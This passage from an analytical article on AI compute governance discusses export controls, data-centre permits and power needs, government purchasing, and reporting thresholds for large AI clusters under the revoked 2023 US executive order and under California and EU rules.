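If investment did collapse, the machines would still exist. Alphabet expects its data centres to last between seven and forty years, so the buildings and power connections would outlive several generations of chips. Older chips can also keep their value. Oracle said on its September earnings call that customers had renewed or taken over every expiring GPU contract that quarter at a price 20% higher, even though most of those GPUs were at least four years old. But this happened during a shortage, and prices would probably fall steeply if demand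 did.

Cheap chips would let public researchers rent or buy far more computing power with the same budget, but would not quickly put governments back in front. Colossus 2 has about 33 times El Capitan's AI computing power. If it stopped growing now and the leading public machines kept improving 1.9-fold a year, they would need about five and a half years to catch up. A government could catch up sooner by buying a bankrupt company's site, or by taking one over to rescue the company's lenders, but it would still need a use for the machine and money for the electricity.

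### Export controls, permits and purchasing

Governments can affect who gets computing power without owning any. Export controls are probably their strongest means of doing this, but only a few countries have that power. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips comes mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Pilz and colleagues point out that the US government could refuse chips to a foreign government whose projects threatened the American lead.

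LineShine's lack of GPUs shows that export controls can influence a machine's design. They cannot remove chips that are already in place, and smugglers have found ways around them. A new administration can also change the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a framework that put conditions on AI chip exports to most countries outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, days before companies had to comply. Export controls also give the US government no power over what American companies build within the country, including in Memphis.

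Permits and electricity matter more for domestic sites. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main limit on growth. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Few places could supply that without help from regulators and grid operators. Splitting the work among several sites would make the power easier to supply, but each site would need its own permits.

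Companies with many sites can tolerate delays at a few of them. Oracle told analysts in September that it was still applying for an air permit in New Mexico and arranging grid power in Wisconsin, but that neither site affected its financial forecast for the year. In the previous three months it had delivered 850 megawatts of AI computing elsewhere, nearly 29 times El Capitan's power. A state can therefore stop one data centre but has much less influence over the whole company.

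Different parts of government may also disagree, as they did over xAI's turbines in Mississippi. Washington has meanwhile offered companies federal land.

Governments have less influence as customers. The Department of Energy wants $1.2 billion for its AI machines and quantum work, which is less than the $1.25 billion that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX each month. A public buyer can still set conditions, such as who may use a machine and where it must be located, but a supplier with richer customers can refuse to accept them. The US government has an unusual advantage because the Defense Production Act lets it require suppliers to fill its orders before those of other customers.

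### Reporting rules

The same act was the legal basis for the first US requirement to report large AI clusters. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of any cluster above a threshold. The order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second until the department chose a different one, and applied it to machines in a single data centre connected by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second.

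An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. The order did not specify a precision, so its threshold was equal to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. At 16 bits, Colossus was just under the threshold in September 2024 and at twice the threshold by early 2025. El Capitan was below it at either precision.

Developers also had to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A cluster at its own reporting threshold could do that many in less than twelve days at its theoretical speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The two thresholds therefore covered roughly the same companies.

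In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but it never took effect. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress has not replaced the reporting requirement.

The rules that now apply in California and the European Union ask for different information.

| Rule | Who must report | Threshold | Information |
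|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Owners of clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Location and computing power |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Developers | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Training plans, security and safety tests |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Serious safety incidents; larger developers also publish safety plans |
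| EU AI Act | Developers | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission; records of computing and energy used |
| EU data-centre energy rules | Data-centre operators | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yearly figures on power, energy and water |

New York has passed a law similar to California's, but neither state requires owners to list their clusters. The EU's energy rules come closest to a register of sites. They cover data centres of 500 kilowatts or more, and 500 kilowatts is only enough for about 340 H100s. But operators don't have to report how many AI chips a site has, and the rules don't apply to the largest AI data centres, which are in the United States.

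### Does private ownership leave governments blind?

Pilz and colleagues argue that governments are becoming less able to track AI development. When a national laboratory ran the leading machine, its government knew how large it was and what it was for. Companies publish less about their research and machines, so a government may not know how much computing power its own country has, let alone how capable the next models will be. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report their largest AI supercomputers and their total computing power. Governments could also gather intelligence on other countries' machines, which might one day help to verify an international agreement.

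The opposite view is that large AI sites are unusually easy to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that computing hardware is easier to detect, count and withhold than data or software, and that a small number of companies supply it. Lennart Heim worked on both this paper and the study by Pilz and colleagues, so the two views do not really come from rival groups.

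The second view is more convincing for hardware. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and nobody can hide a gigawatt site from satellites. Epoch AI, which has no legal power to demand information, has found almost half of the world's working capacity. A government that could demand chip sales records from Nvidia and electricity bills from utilities would surely find much more. Owners could easily report their chips because they already know how many they have.

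But a satellite image or an electricity bill reveals very little about what the chips are doing, which might be training a dangerous model or choosing advertisements. One company may also divide a training run between several sites, or rent from several owners, none of whom sees all the work. A few large companies may be easy to find but hard to regulate if a government depends on them for investment or military technology.

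The revoked American order dealt with part of this problem by placing duties on both owners and developers. At Colossus 1, for instance, SpaceX could report how many chips there are and how much power they draw, but only Anthropic could say what it was using them for.
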